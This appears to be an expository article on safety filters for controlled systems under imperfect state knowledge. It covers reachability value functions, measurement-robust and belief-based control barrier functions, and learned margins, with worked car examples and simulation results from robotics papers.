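# Safety filters that assume the state is known, and agents that act on partly known worlds

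## What a safety filter needs to know about the state of the world

A safety filter checks each action an agent proposes and replaces any that would make a failure unavoidable. The agent can be a planning algorithm, a neural network or a person at a steering wheel. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) lists automated vehicles, legged robots and aerial navigation among the existing uses. Researchers have also begun to build filters for language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools to do things like read web pages, edit files and place orders.

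Safety filters are attractive because nobody has to prove anything about the agent itself. For each action the agent proposes, the filter only has to determine whether a way to safety will still exist afterwards. That depends on the current state of the world, which the classical theory assumes the filter knows exactly. A real filter has only observations, such as a radar reading, a camera image, or the text that a tool returned.

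### State, observation and failure

The state is everything about the world at one moment that the future and the safety condition depend on. For a car heading straight at a wall, the state is two numbers, the distance to the wall and the speed. The car's colour doesn't affect whether it stops in time, so it is not in the state. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial built around cars on race tracks, uses five numbers for a simple car: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. A more realistic model with steering angle and tire slip uses seven.

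An observation is what the agent or the filter receives, such as a laser scan of the track edges, a photograph, or a web page. It may reveal the state completely or hardly at all.

The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter, such as any position off the track. A filter that checks only for these states would act too late. A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s is still outside the failure set, but it can no longer avoid the crash. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of the field is that actions that break no rule now can still steer a system into states from which it cannot avoid catastrophe.

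Wang and colleagues divide a safety filter into a monitor that judges the proposed action, a fallback policy (the controller that takes over when the filter rejects an action), and a rule for how the fallback policy overrides the proposed action.

### A car and a wall

Suppose the car is doing 10 m/s and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s². It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. If the filter knows the distance and speed exactly, it can leave the driver in control until the wall is 10 m away, and must then brake fully. Braking fully from 11 m would take control a metre earlier than necessary, while braking from 9 m would let the car hit the wall at a little over 3 m/s.

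The useful quantity here is the distance that would remain after a full stop, d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the wall in metres and v is the vehicle's speed. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) works through nearly the same case and explains that d alone is not enough, because a vehicle that reaches the limit still moving forward will be carried past it by inertia, however hard it brakes.

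### The safety equation

For a car and a wall one can write that quantity down by inspection. For most systems one can't, and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the general method for computing it. In discrete time, and in the notation of *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, with l for the distance to failure, the method comes down to one equation:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

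Here s is the state, a is an action, and the dynamics function f gives the next state, f(s, a), if the system takes action a in state s. The function l measures how far s is from the failure set and is negative inside it. The safety value function V gives, for each state, the closest the system will come to failure if the controller does the best it can from there on. If V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable from s.

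The equation works because the worst moment on the best available course is either now or later. If it is now, V(s) is l(s); if it is later, V(s) is the value of the next state under the action that makes that value largest. Because V appears on both sides, one starts with V = l and repeatedly applies the right-hand side at every state, looking one step further ahead with each pass. On a grid of states, this becomes infeasible beyond about six dimensions, according to Wang and colleagues, and people then train neural networks to approximate V.

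With disturbances such as wind, the calculation becomes a game against an adversary who picks the worst disturbance. The unsafe set, also called the backward reachable tube, contains the states from which failure can no longer be ruled out.

Given V, the filter's rule is short. It lets an action through only while the next state, f(s, a), has positive value. Otherwise it applies the fallback action, the one with the highest next value. (Conventions differ at exactly zero. Wang and colleagues count it as safe, which for the car means stopping with the bumper touching the wall, and the example here does the same.)

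In the car example V is just d − v²/10. Say the wall is 12 m away and the filter decides every tenth of a second:

| Action for the next 0.1 s | Distance afterwards | Speed afterwards | Value of the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake fully | 11.025 m | 9.5 m/s | 2.00 m |
| Hold speed | 11.000 m | 10.0 m/s | 1.00 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 10.975 m | 10.5 m/s | −0.05 m |

The filter permits holding speed but rejects accelerating, even though accelerating would leave the car almost 11 m from the wall. If the driver holds speed, the car reaches a point 10 m from the wall, where another tenth of a second at that speed would bring the value to −1. The filter therefore brakes, and the car stops at the wall.

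A common variant, the least-restrictive filter, checks only the value of the current state and takes over when that value falls to zero. In continuous time this works just as well, but in practice controllers act at intervals. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) shows how the system can jump into the unsafe set between two checks. At 10.5 m the car's value is +0.5, so the filter does nothing. A tenth of a second later the value is −0.5, and braking can no longer keep the car safe. Borquez therefore enlarges the unsafe set by the distance the system could travel in one interval.

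### Control barrier functions

A filter that takes over at the last possible moment is jerky, and a control barrier function gives a gentler one. This is a function h that is positive on a safe set, and the controller must limit how fast h decreases so that the system stays in the set. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the underlying mathematics to work by Nagumo in the 1940s. In the discrete-time form that Oh and colleagues use, h may shrink by at most a fixed fraction of its current value at each step, and the filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the agent proposed.

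Suppose again that h = d − v²/10, and that the filter lets h fall by at most one fifth per step. Holding 10 m/s reduces h by 1 m every tenth of a second, which is acceptable only while h is at least 5 m. The filter therefore starts to reduce the speed 15 m from the wall instead of braking hard at 10 m. Adding a fixed safety margin to the stopping distance is also common, as in *Multi-Agent Obstacle Avoidance using Velocity Obstacles and Control Barrier Functions* (2024). Drivers seem to like filters that intervene gradually. In a racing simulator study with 83 people, Oh and colleagues found that their smooth filter beat a last-moment one on comfort and on the driver's sense of control, and was at least as robust.

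The equation for V has one solution, which defines the largest possible safe set. Many different functions qualify as barriers, but most protect a smaller set, and someone has to find one. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, also call standard barrier filters myopic because they use only the current state, whereas V accounts for future states. Where V is smooth enough, it is itself a valid barrier function.

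### Where the true state enters

A safety filter needs the state s to compute V and h, which are both functions of s, and to make the prediction f(s, a). Some learned filters avoid the prediction. Oh and colleagues, for example, train a network that scores a state and an action together, so their filter still needs the state but doesn't need a model of the car's dynamics.

The choice of fallback action also depends on the state, which is easier to overlook because the fallback in the car example is always full braking. If the car can steer, the best action is to steer right when an obstacle is slightly to the left of its path, and left when the obstacle is slightly to the right. A filter that has the obstacle on the wrong side can intervene at the right moment and still steer into it.

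A safety filter also depends on recognising failure. The function l takes a state and returns a distance to failure, and someone has to be able to evaluate it, at least while computing V. This is easy in one of the race-car experiments of Wang and colleagues, because the simulator holds the car's true position and returns l at every step. It is much harder for a robot arm that must not spill the contents of a container, or for a chatbot. *Human-AI Safety* describes a dialogue in which the AI system ought to specify a microwave-safe bowl before anything goes wrong. The material of the user's bowl is part of the state, but it may never come up in the conversation.

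An error in the state differs from an error in V, and most published tests measure only errors in V. On their simpler track, Wang and colleagues compared filters built in several ways. The filter with the numerically computed V finished all 100 runs without a collision, while one with a hand-derived barrier function, which classed many unsafe states as safe, finished 68. The difference came from the quality of the function, not from uncertainty about the car's position. Borquez explicitly assumes "perfect state estimation and an exact dynamics model" to isolate the effect of late intervention. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a 100% safety rate from this kind of test carries over to a real vehicle only as far as the vehicle's sensors allow.

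### A guarantee with an "if" in it

The theorem behind the filter guarantees that if the system is in a state s where V(s) is not negative, and the filter applies its rule from then on, the system never enters the failure set. A real filter usually works from a state estimate, its best single guess at the state, computed from observations. It therefore checks only that V is not negative at the estimate. The theorem requires V to be non-negative at the true state, and nothing in the computation of V ensures that one follows from the other.

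A small sensor error is enough to make the car crash. If the range sensor reads one metre too long, the filter brakes when the reading is 10 m but the wall is only 9 m away. The car then hits the wall even though the filter's logic is valid.

Paudel and Borquez (2026) argue in *Estimation-Aware Reachability* that running the classical filter on an estimate is unsound for two reasons. First, the true state may already be unsafe by the time the filter engages. Second, the estimation error, the gap between the true state and the estimate, keeps changing as new measurements arrive, so an allowance that covers it now may not cover it later. Wang and colleagues list partial observability and measurement noise among the open limitations of the whole approach.

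The same gap appears in a much more ambitious proposal. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful AI systems, and that such systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Three components would produce the guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. A safety filter fits this pattern fairly closely, with f as the world model, the requirement that l stay non-negative as the specification, and calculating V as the verifier's work.

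In the formal definition, the AI system acts on a history of observations, while the world model runs on states. The verifier receives only the system and the world model, so the present state has to come from elsewhere. A safety proof for the car can't cover every possible starting state, since no driver is safe at 10 m/s from five metres away. The starting state must therefore be a premise, and for a filter in operation that premise is the state estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise the difficulty, noting in passing that even perfect physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to be inferred from data, with conservative allowance for uncertainty. This inference happens outside the proof, so the proof's guarantee depends on how accurate the inference is.

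They also give a simple way to adjust confidence in a safety guarantee when one of its premises is doubtful. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, confidence in a policy proven safe for n steps should be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one in a thousand chance of error per step, this lower bound falls to about 37% over a thousand steps. A state estimate with the same error rate would lower the bound by the same amount.

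Dalrymple and colleagues would add a run-time monitor that looks for signs that the world model is inaccurate, with a trustworthy backup system to take over. This helps against some errors, but it would not help against the distance sensor that reads a metre too long. Because the error is constant, the readings shrink just as the model predicts, first at steady speed and then under braking, until the car hits the wall.

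Researchers have tried five ways of doing without exact knowledge of the state. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, keep an estimate of the state, bound its error statistically and add a margin. Paudel and Borquez compute safety over beliefs, so the value function takes in both the estimate and its uncertainty. Latent safety filters, which include *CrossSafe*, replace the hand-picked state with a latent state, the internal vector in which a neural network summarises what a robot's cameras have seen. For language-model agents, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train a monitor on the model's internal representation of the text it is working with. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) reduces the agent's whole transcript to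 a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has write permission.

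## Bounding the estimation error and adding a margin

The simplest remedy for a state estimate that may be wrong is to find out how wrong it can be, and to permit only actions that would be safe from every state within that range. Suppose the car's range sensor can be off by up to 1 m and its speedometer by up to 0.5 m/s. When they read d and v, the wall could be as near as d − 1 and the speed as high as v + 0.5, so the filter has to brake once

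d − 1 = (v + 0.5)²/10

At a speed reading of 10 m/s, the filter brakes when the measured distance is 10.5²/10 + 1, or about 12.0 m, whereas a filter with exact knowledge would wait until 10 m. If both errors are at their worst, the car stops right at the wall, so the sensor that always reads a metre too long no longer causes a crash.

This approach leaves the value function unchanged, and the filter only has to evaluate it at the worst state the error limits allow. As long as the errors stay within those limits, the car is guaranteed, not just likely, to avoid the wall. Better sensors shrink the margin, and with perfect sensors the filter is the same as the original. The margin's drawback is also easy to see. The car stops 2 m short of the wall if the readings are exact, and 4 m short if both errors are in the harmless direction. The filter never lets the measured distance to the wall fall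 below 1 m, however slowly the car moves.

In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) apply the same idea to Hamilton-Jacobi reachability in general. Their filter considers every state in range and every possible disturbance, and allows an action if the lowest resulting value is not negative. Otherwise it takes the action whose lowest value is highest. They tested it on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s along a runway 20 m wide, with a neural network estimating position and heading from camera images of 8 × 16 pixels. An attacker could make the unfiltered aircraft leave the runway by changing the pixels very slightly, but the filter kept it on. The proof covers only systems with a single control input, and it requires one direction of control that is safe for all the states in range. That direction is obvious near the edge of a runway, but it may not exist if an obstacle could lie on either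 side of the path.

### The measurement-robust condition

For control barrier functions the margin takes more work, because the filter has to limit a rate of change. In continuous time the ordinary condition is

A(s) + B(s)·u ≥ −α(h(s))

Here u is the control input, A(s) is the rate at which h would change with no control, and B(s) is how much each unit of control adds to that rate. The function α sets how fast h may fall. It is zero when h is zero and grows with h.

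Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, asked what a filter should demand if it has only an estimate ŝ that lies within ε of the true state. They use Lipschitz constants, which cap how steep a function can be. If A has Lipschitz constant L_A, then A(s) is at most L_A·ε lower than A(ŝ). The same reasoning applies to α(h(s)), with constant L_α, and to B(s), with constant L_B. Subtracting all three worst cases gives

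A(ŝ) + B(ŝ)·u − (L_A + L_α)ε − L_B·ε·|u| ≥ −α(h(ŝ))

Any input that satisfies this condition at the estimate also satisfies the ordinary condition at the true state. A function h for which such an input always exists is called a measurement-robust control barrier function.

The last term grows with the size of the control input because the input multiplies any error in B. In the car example, B is v/5 and u is the braking, so a speed error of 0.5 m/s makes the effect of the brakes uncertain by 0.1 m/s for each m/s² of braking, or 0.5 m/s at full braking. If L_B·ε is larger than |B(ŝ)|, a larger input loses more safety in the worst case than it gains, and the condition can hold only where the system would stay safe with no control. Each state therefore has a largest tolerable error, which Dean and colleagues calculate. Beyond it, a barrier that works with exact knowledge is no longer measurement-robust.

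The condition is also more cautious than necessary, because it subtracts a margin for each error separately even when the errors cancel. At full braking, the car's motion lowers h at rate v and the brakes raise it at the same rate, so h stays constant at any speed. The condition still subtracts 0.5 m/s for the error in A and another 0.5 m/s for the error in B. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) instead considers the whole set of possible states at once, which made the filter less conservative than the alternatives in the paper's simulations.

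### From a Segway to a learned margin

Dean and colleagues tested their condition only in simulation. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, were the first to test it on hardware, using a robotic Segway that drove at its top speed of 1 m/s towards a limit 2 m from the origin. They compared position estimates from a stereo camera with motion-capture and wheel-encoder data, and chose an error bound of 0.4 m. The filter ran on board 250 times a second. With an ordinary barrier filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit but the real Segway crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the measurement-robust filter, both stayed within it. This is good evidence that the margin keeps the system within its limit when the error bound is right, but the test covered only one simple manoeuvre and the bound was fitted to the same machine.

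A fixed margin, however, has to cover the worst case, so it is larger than necessary the rest of the time. Even with constant sensor errors, the car needs a margin of 2.0 m at 10 m/s and 4.0 m at 30 m/s, because the same speed error matters more at higher speeds. Keeping a margin of 4.0 m at all times would be safe, but twice as large as necessary at 10 m/s. Sensor errors also vary, which changes the margin the car needs. Much of the later work tries to reduce the margin, or at least to avoid fixing it in advance.

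Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, treat measurement error as actuation error. A controller that acts on the wrong state gives the wrong command, which has the same effect as a faulty motor altering the right one. They replace the Lipschitz terms with a simpler margin:

A(ŝ) + B(ŝ)·u + α(h(ŝ)) ≥ γ₁|B(ŝ)| + γ₂|B(ŝ)|²

If the wrong command differs from the right one by no more than γ₁, the system stays in the original safe set. If it differs by more, the system may leave that set, but only by a limited amount, which a larger γ₂ reduces. The designer can keep the existing barrier h and needs an error bound only to work out what the controller guarantees, not to build it.

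However, large values of γ₁ and γ₂ make the command change sharply with small changes in the state. The same measurement error then produces a larger error in the command, and past some point the tolerance shrinks. Large values also make the controller conservative. In a simulated corridor extending 1 unit to either side of its centre line, the ordinary barrier failed at an error of 0.1. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and the same error, the robot stayed close to the centre instead of following its intended path.

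The claim that any existing barrier will work also depends on unlimited control. On the boundary of the car's safe set, full braking is only just enough to keep h from falling, so no braking is left for the extra margin. The designer would need a different barrier, for example one designed for braking at 4 m/s² instead of 5. With that barrier, the filter could not let the car hold 10 m/s closer than 12.5 m from the wall, which is no better than simple padding.

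In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) adjust γ₁ and γ₂ while the robot is running. At each step, their method samples states within the current error bound, calculates how much the command would vary between them, and chooses the values of γ₁ and γ₂ that minimize the possible violation. This worked better than earlier versions on a tracked robot among obstacles, but the samples can miss the worst state.

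*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, August 2026) goes further by training a small neural network to supply the margin. The network takes the state estimate and the current error bound and outputs the amount to subtract from the barrier condition. It first learns to imitate a slower filter, which uses the worst value of A(s) + α(h(s)) over the states in range but computes B only at the estimate. This lets the filter pick one side of an obstacle, whereas a filter that must meet the condition at every state in range tends to stall. The researchers then simulate the whole system and adjust the network so that the margin shrinks wherever the true path is safer than necessary.

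They compared the filters on a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables, using 1,000 runs for each. These are the results with the error parameter at 0.3, which in a simpler planar version of the test meant position errors of up to 0.3 m:

| Filter | Unsafe runs | Ran out of time | Average time to goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
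| Robust barrier, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
| Robust barrier, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| Adaptive robust barrier (Daş and colleagues) | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| Whole-set filter (Tan and colleagues) | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| Slower filter that the network imitates | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

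Rober and colleagues also tried the learned margin on a four-legged robot that had to pass two obstacles using only odometry. The odometry underestimated the distance travelled by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The ordinary barrier filter avoided collisions in seven of ten trials, and the filter with the learned margin avoided them in all ten.

These are the best results so far for a margin, with almost no loss of speed. But the learned margin has no formal guarantee, whereas the slower filter has a quick check that can certify its chosen action as safe for every state in range. The simulations also tested the network on the same kind of error it was trained on, a constant offset drawn at random from within the bound. The robot trials are a harder test because real drift builds up over time, but ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate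 of about one in four.

### Where the bound comes from

All of these guarantees depend on the size of the error, which someone has to specify. A sensor's specification is the obvious source, but it may not give a true maximum. Sensor noise is usually modeled with a Gaussian distribution, which has no maximum, so any hard limit is a chosen cut-off.

An observer is an algorithm that predicts the next state from a model and corrects the prediction with each new sensor reading. Its estimate can be more accurate than the raw reading. *Observer-Based Environment Robust Control Barrier Functions for Safety-critical Control with Dynamic Obstacles* (Quan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) simulates a car changing lanes while another car moves across towards it. The sensor could be wrong by up to 0.2 m, but the observer's error stayed below 0.16 m. With the observer, the car kept its distance using gentler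 control than it needed with a filter whose margin covered the full sensor error.

The improvement comes with more assumptions. For linear systems, *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) gives an error bound with two parts: the initial error, which fades as readings come in, and the effect of noise, which doesn't. Using the bound requires a limit on the initial error, a limit on the noise, and a correct model of the system. The analysis deliberately leaves out disturbances such as wind.

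With cameras and neural networks, people mostly measure the errors in calibration data against a better instrument and choose a bound that covers them, as Cosner and colleagues did. A later error can still exceed that bound. In one simulation, Dean and colleagues estimated a Segway's position and pitch from images with a model trained on 800 examples, and gave the filter a margin for errors up to 0.2. The largest error in the run with that margin was 0.201, so the theorem didn't apply at that moment, though the Segway stayed safe.

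An error of 0.201 is a near miss. When a learned perception module leaves its training data, the error can be of any size. Dean and colleagues model this with a bound of the form

error ≤ Lr + σ/√n

where n is the number of training examples whose states lie within a distance r of the current one, and L and σ are constants. With many examples nearby the second term is small. With none it is infinite, and there is no bound. The remedy they draw from this is to collect training data densely over the whole safe set, and most densely where the barrier tolerates the least error. That is feasible for a Segway in front of a fixed camera. It is much harder for a car in traffic, and even a complete set of positions would not be enough there, because the analysis treats the image as a fixed function of the state. If the light changes, the same state produces a different image. Dean and colleagues also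 point out that machine learning research usually studies average error, while a safety filter needs a limit that holds at every single point.

Formal verification of the network solves only part of this problem. For each new image, *GUARDIAN* computes how far the network's estimate could move if an attacker had changed the pixels by up to a given amount. This guarantees a bound on the effect of tampering, but not on the estimate's error on a clean image of an unfamiliar runway, where the network's output may be stable but wrong. To account for that error, the filter adds a fixed calibration error, which has the same weakness as any other number taken from past data.

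### When the error grows

A margin that correctly covers the error when the filter makes its check can still be too small later. One reason is that a small error in the present state can become a large one by the time the fallback policy has finished. In the car's 2 m margin, only 1 m is for the range sensor. The other metre is for speedometer error, because a car going 0.5 m/s faster than its speedometer reads travels about 1 m further during a two-second stop. If the designer allowed only for the present error in position, the car would brake at a measured 11 m and, in the worst case, hit the wall at about 3 m/s.

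Van Wijk and colleagues give a general limit on this growth. If the estimate is off by ε now, then after the fallback has run for a time τ, the gap between the true and the predicted state is at most

ε·e^(Kτ)

where K depends on how steeply the dynamics vary with the state and on the largest control input. The exponential makes the formula very cautious. For the car K is 1 per second, and over a two-second stop the formula allows for an error of 8.3 (counting metres and metres per second alike). Their sharper formula for linear systems gives 2.7, while the position error can really reach only 2 m. Van Wijk and colleagues accept that the general version may be impractical for steep dynamics and suits short horizons.

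Their filter draws an envelope of this width around the predicted fallback path. The whole envelope must stay safe and end in a region where the fallback can hold the system indefinitely. Under these conditions, they prove that a safe input always exists, even with limited braking, which the simpler margins do not ensure.

The estimation error can also grow over time. Daş and colleagues describe vehicles that navigate by camera and inertial sensors, whose position error increases until the next satellite fix. If the car lost its range sensor and had to rely on a speedometer off by 0.5 m/s, the possible error of 1 m would become 2 m after two seconds and 6 m after ten, so a fixed margin of 1 m would soon be too small. The four-legged robot had the same problem, so Rober and colleagues made its error bound grow during each trial.

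Updating the bound is enough for the car. Each check ensures that the true state will still be safe at the next step, and if the range of possible states then widens, the filter brakes, which is the right response to every state in that range. Updating the bound is not enough for a system whose fallback depends on the state. While the error is small, the filter may correctly let a vehicle continue towards an obstacle because it can still swerve left. If the error then grows until the obstacle could be on either side, a safe swerve still exists, but the filter can't determine which direction is safe. To prevent this, the filter would have to act while the estimate is still good, so it needs to predict how uncertain the estimate will become. A value function of the state alone can't account for that uncertainty, so Paudel and Borquez make it one of the function's inputs. They also compare their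 filter with constant margins in simulation.

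## Computing safety over beliefs instead of states

Future uncertainty is often predictable, because it depends on where the system goes and what its sensors can detect there. A car that locates itself by a radio beacon gets accurate readings near the beacon and poor ones far away. Driving away from the beacon therefore changes both the car's position and the accuracy of the filter's position estimate.

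A filter that computes safety over beliefs can take both changes into account. A belief is a probability distribution over states given everything observed so far. Many robots already maintain one, usually with a Kalman filter, an observer (or estimator) that keeps a covariance matrix alongside its estimate of the state. The matrix describes how large the error in each variable is likely to be and how errors in different variables vary together. The uncertainty usually grows between measurements and shrinks with each new one. If the errors are Gaussian, the estimate and the covariance specify the whole distribution.

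The drawback is that a belief takes more numbers to describe than a state. For a system with n state variables, the estimate takes n numbers and the covariance takes n(n + 1)/2, so a belief about a quadrotor with 12 state variables takes 90 numbers.

### A barrier function on the belief

Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, found a cheap way to use such a belief. Suppose a drone moving along a line must stay below position 2 with 99% probability. If the estimate is μ and its standard deviation is σ, their barrier function is

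h = 2 − μ − 2.33σ

This is positive when more than 99% of the distribution lies on the safe side of the wall. The 2.33σ margin scales with the current uncertainty, so designers don't have to specify a largest possible error. The controller searches only over the control inputs (four for a quadrotor), so it can run up to 1,000 times a second however large the belief is.

They tested the belief barrier on a small quadrotor in a U-shaped corridor, where the accuracy and frequency of the position readings varied from one stretch to the next. An ordinary barrier applied to the estimate failed to keep the drone within the limits. With the belief barrier, the drone had no collisions in 20 runs, although it stopped in front of an obstacle and took 5 to 10 seconds to edge round its wider side. In another test, the drone could measure only its velocity, so its position became increasingly uncertain.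 A human pilot kept trying to steer it out of the permitted region, and the filter held it further and further from the edges.

Measurements cause a problem for this method. The barrier condition can control the belief between measurements, when it changes smoothly, but a new measurement makes it jump. Suppose the drone's position has a variance of 0.3 and the sensor's noise has a variance of 0.1. The 99% margin is then 1.27. The next reading will halve the margin to 0.64, but it will also shift the position estimate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.47. If the drone was at the edge of the safe set, there is about a 9% chance that the estimate will shift towards the wall by more than the 0.64 freed by the smaller margin, making the belief unsafe.

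Vahs and colleagues therefore add a further margin, which limits the chance of such a jump at each measurement to a chosen level. In 100 simulated runs past a round obstacle, the robot collided once without this margin and never with it set to limit the chance to 1%.

### The next measurement as an adversary

Paudel and Borquez include the belief in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, so their filter accounts for future measurements as well as future motion. The value function depends on the estimate, its covariance and any variables known exactly. Computing it requires knowing how each of these will change.

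For a position in one dimension, the estimate changes at the rate

modelled velocity + (σ²/r)·e

where r is the noise level of the sensor and e is the innovation, meaning the actual measurement minus the one the estimator expected. The less certain the estimate is compared with the sensor, the further a surprising measurement moves it. The variance changes at the rate

q − σ⁴/r

Here q is the rate at which unpredictable motion adds uncertainty, and σ⁴/r is the rate at which measurements remove it. The two balance when σ² = √(qr). This second formula has no random terms, so the filter can compute σ in advance along any route. If r grows with distance from a beacon, a route away from the beacon leads to a larger σ.

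The innovation, however, is random. Paudel and Borquez treat it as one more move by the adversary, who may pick any value up to κ standard deviations:

|e| ≤ κ√(σ² + r)

This is more pessimistic than reality in one respect, because the adversary can push the estimate in the worst direction at every instant, while real surprises scatter around zero and largely cancel.

The failure set also has to grow with the uncertainty. If l is the distance from the estimated position to failure, the new distance is

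l(belief) = l(estimate) − κσ

In two or three dimensions, σ is the standard deviation in the direction where the position is least certain. The rest of the computation is the familiar game of the best control against the worst disturbance and the worst innovation. The three problems in the paper have beliefs with six or nine variables, so a neural network approximates V. If the initial uncertainty and the unpredictable motion are both zero, the result is the ordinary value function.

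### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem applies to a single moment and assumes that the position error is Gaussian with the covariance that the estimator reports. If V is positive at the current belief, the true position is outside the failure set with at least the probability that a Gaussian error stays within κ standard deviations.

V is the closest the belief will come to the enlarged failure set from now on, so it can't exceed the present value of l(belief). A positive V therefore means the estimated position is more than κσ from failure. If the error is within κ standard deviations, the true position is at most κσ from the estimate, so it can't be in the failure set.

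For a position in two dimensions, the probability is

1 − exp(−κ²/2)

which is 0.989 for κ = 3 and 0.865 for κ = 2.

The same argument would work with l(belief) in place of the value function V. V is meant to keep the belief outside the enlarged failure set later, but it can do that only while the innovations stay within the adversary's limit, and real innovations are unbounded. The figure of 0.989 doesn't include the chance that a larger innovation pushes the belief into the unsafe set.

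### Three simulations

Paudel and Borquez compared their filter with the ordinary filter, two filters with constant margins, and a belief barrier. Both margins are κ standard deviations, the smaller calculated at the estimator's usual uncertainty and the larger at a high uncertainty chosen as a maximum.

The first simulation is a pursuit game. An evader moving at 0.75 m/s tries to hold its course, while an equally fast pursuer, who can see the true positions, tries to come within 0.25 m. The evader has to estimate where the pursuer is. Each filter was run 7,500 times, for five seconds per run, at each of three levels of starting variance, with κ = 3.

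| Filter | Collisions, variance 0.001 | Collisions, variance 0.025 | Collisions, variance 0.05 | Runs in which it intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 28.0% | 25.4% | – |
| Ordinary | 30.4% | 26.9% | 24.3% | 20–23% |
| Constant margin, 0.67 m | 10.7% | 8.5% | 7.1% | 47–77% |
| Constant margin, 0.82 m | 7.2% | 5.0% | 4.1% | 53–86% |
| Belief barrier | 7.7% | 5.2% | 3.8% | 51–76% |
| Value function over beliefs | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 91–100% |

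(Collisions probably fall as the starting variance rises because the runs began 0.3 m outside the belief-based unsafe set, which is larger when uncertainty is greater.)

The ordinary filter is almost useless here because the pursuer is already too close when it intervenes. The constant margins help much more, but corrections to the estimate gradually use them up. A value function that assumes the state is known exactly doesn't account for those corrections, so the estimate can end up inside the padded set even if the evader steers perfectly.

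The belief-based filter had by far the fewest collisions. But it intervened in nearly every run, even though about 70% of runs ended safely with no filter. Its unsafe set covered on average 14 to 37 times the area of the ordinary filter's, partly because Paudel and Borquez deliberately made the sensor very noisy. At the usual uncertainty, the pursuer's position has a standard deviation of 0.22 m in each direction, nearly the collision distance, and the adversary can shift the estimate at up to 0.95 m/s in each direction, faster than either vehicle moves. None of the other filters was as safe, so these results don't show whether a still larger constant margin would have done as well with fewer interventions.

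The quadrotor simulation allows that comparison. The quadrotor flies towards a goal behind an obstacle of radius 0.5 m, in the worst possible wind, and estimates only its position. Each row is based on 2,000 runs.

| Filter | Collisions | Average clearance | Distance from obstacle's centre at first intervention | Total correction to the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8% | −0.08 m | 0.78 m | 3.47 |
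| Constant margin, 0.30 m (κ = 2) | 4.20% | 0.27 m | 1.13 m | 3.38 |
| Constant margin, 0.46 m (κ = 3) | 0.20% | 0.43 m | 1.29 m | 3.39 |
| Constant margin, 0.55 m (κ = 2) | 0% | 0.52 m | 1.38 m | 3.47 |
| Constant margin, 0.82 m (κ = 3) | 0% | 0.79 m | 1.63 m | 3.61 |
| Belief barrier, κ = 2 | 16.7% | 0.13 m | 1.88 m | 7.77 |
| Belief barrier, κ = 3 | 2.50% | 0.28 m | 1.96 m | 7.98 |
| Value function over beliefs, κ = 2 | 1.55% | 0.32 m | 1.22 m | 3.03 |
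| Value function over beliefs, κ = 3 | 0% | 0.49 m | 1.41 m | 2.93 |

The belief-based filter at κ = 3 and the largest constant margin are both collision-free, but the filter lets the quadrotor fly 0.30 m closer to the obstacle on average and corrects the controls 19% less. A constant margin of 0.55 m is also collision-free and keeps the quadrotor only slightly farther from the obstacle than the filter does, so the filter's main advantage over a well-chosen constant margin is gentler control.

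That is less surprising than it looks, because the uncertainty in this simulation never changes. The estimator starts at its steady state, and nothing the quadrotor does affects the variance. The constant margins of 0.30 m and 0.46 m equal the belief-based filter's allowances at κ = 2 and κ = 3. The belief-based filter still had fewer collisions at κ = 2 (1.55% against 4.20%), presumably because it accounts for corrections to the estimate. At κ = 3, the difference of four collisions against none is too small to mean much.

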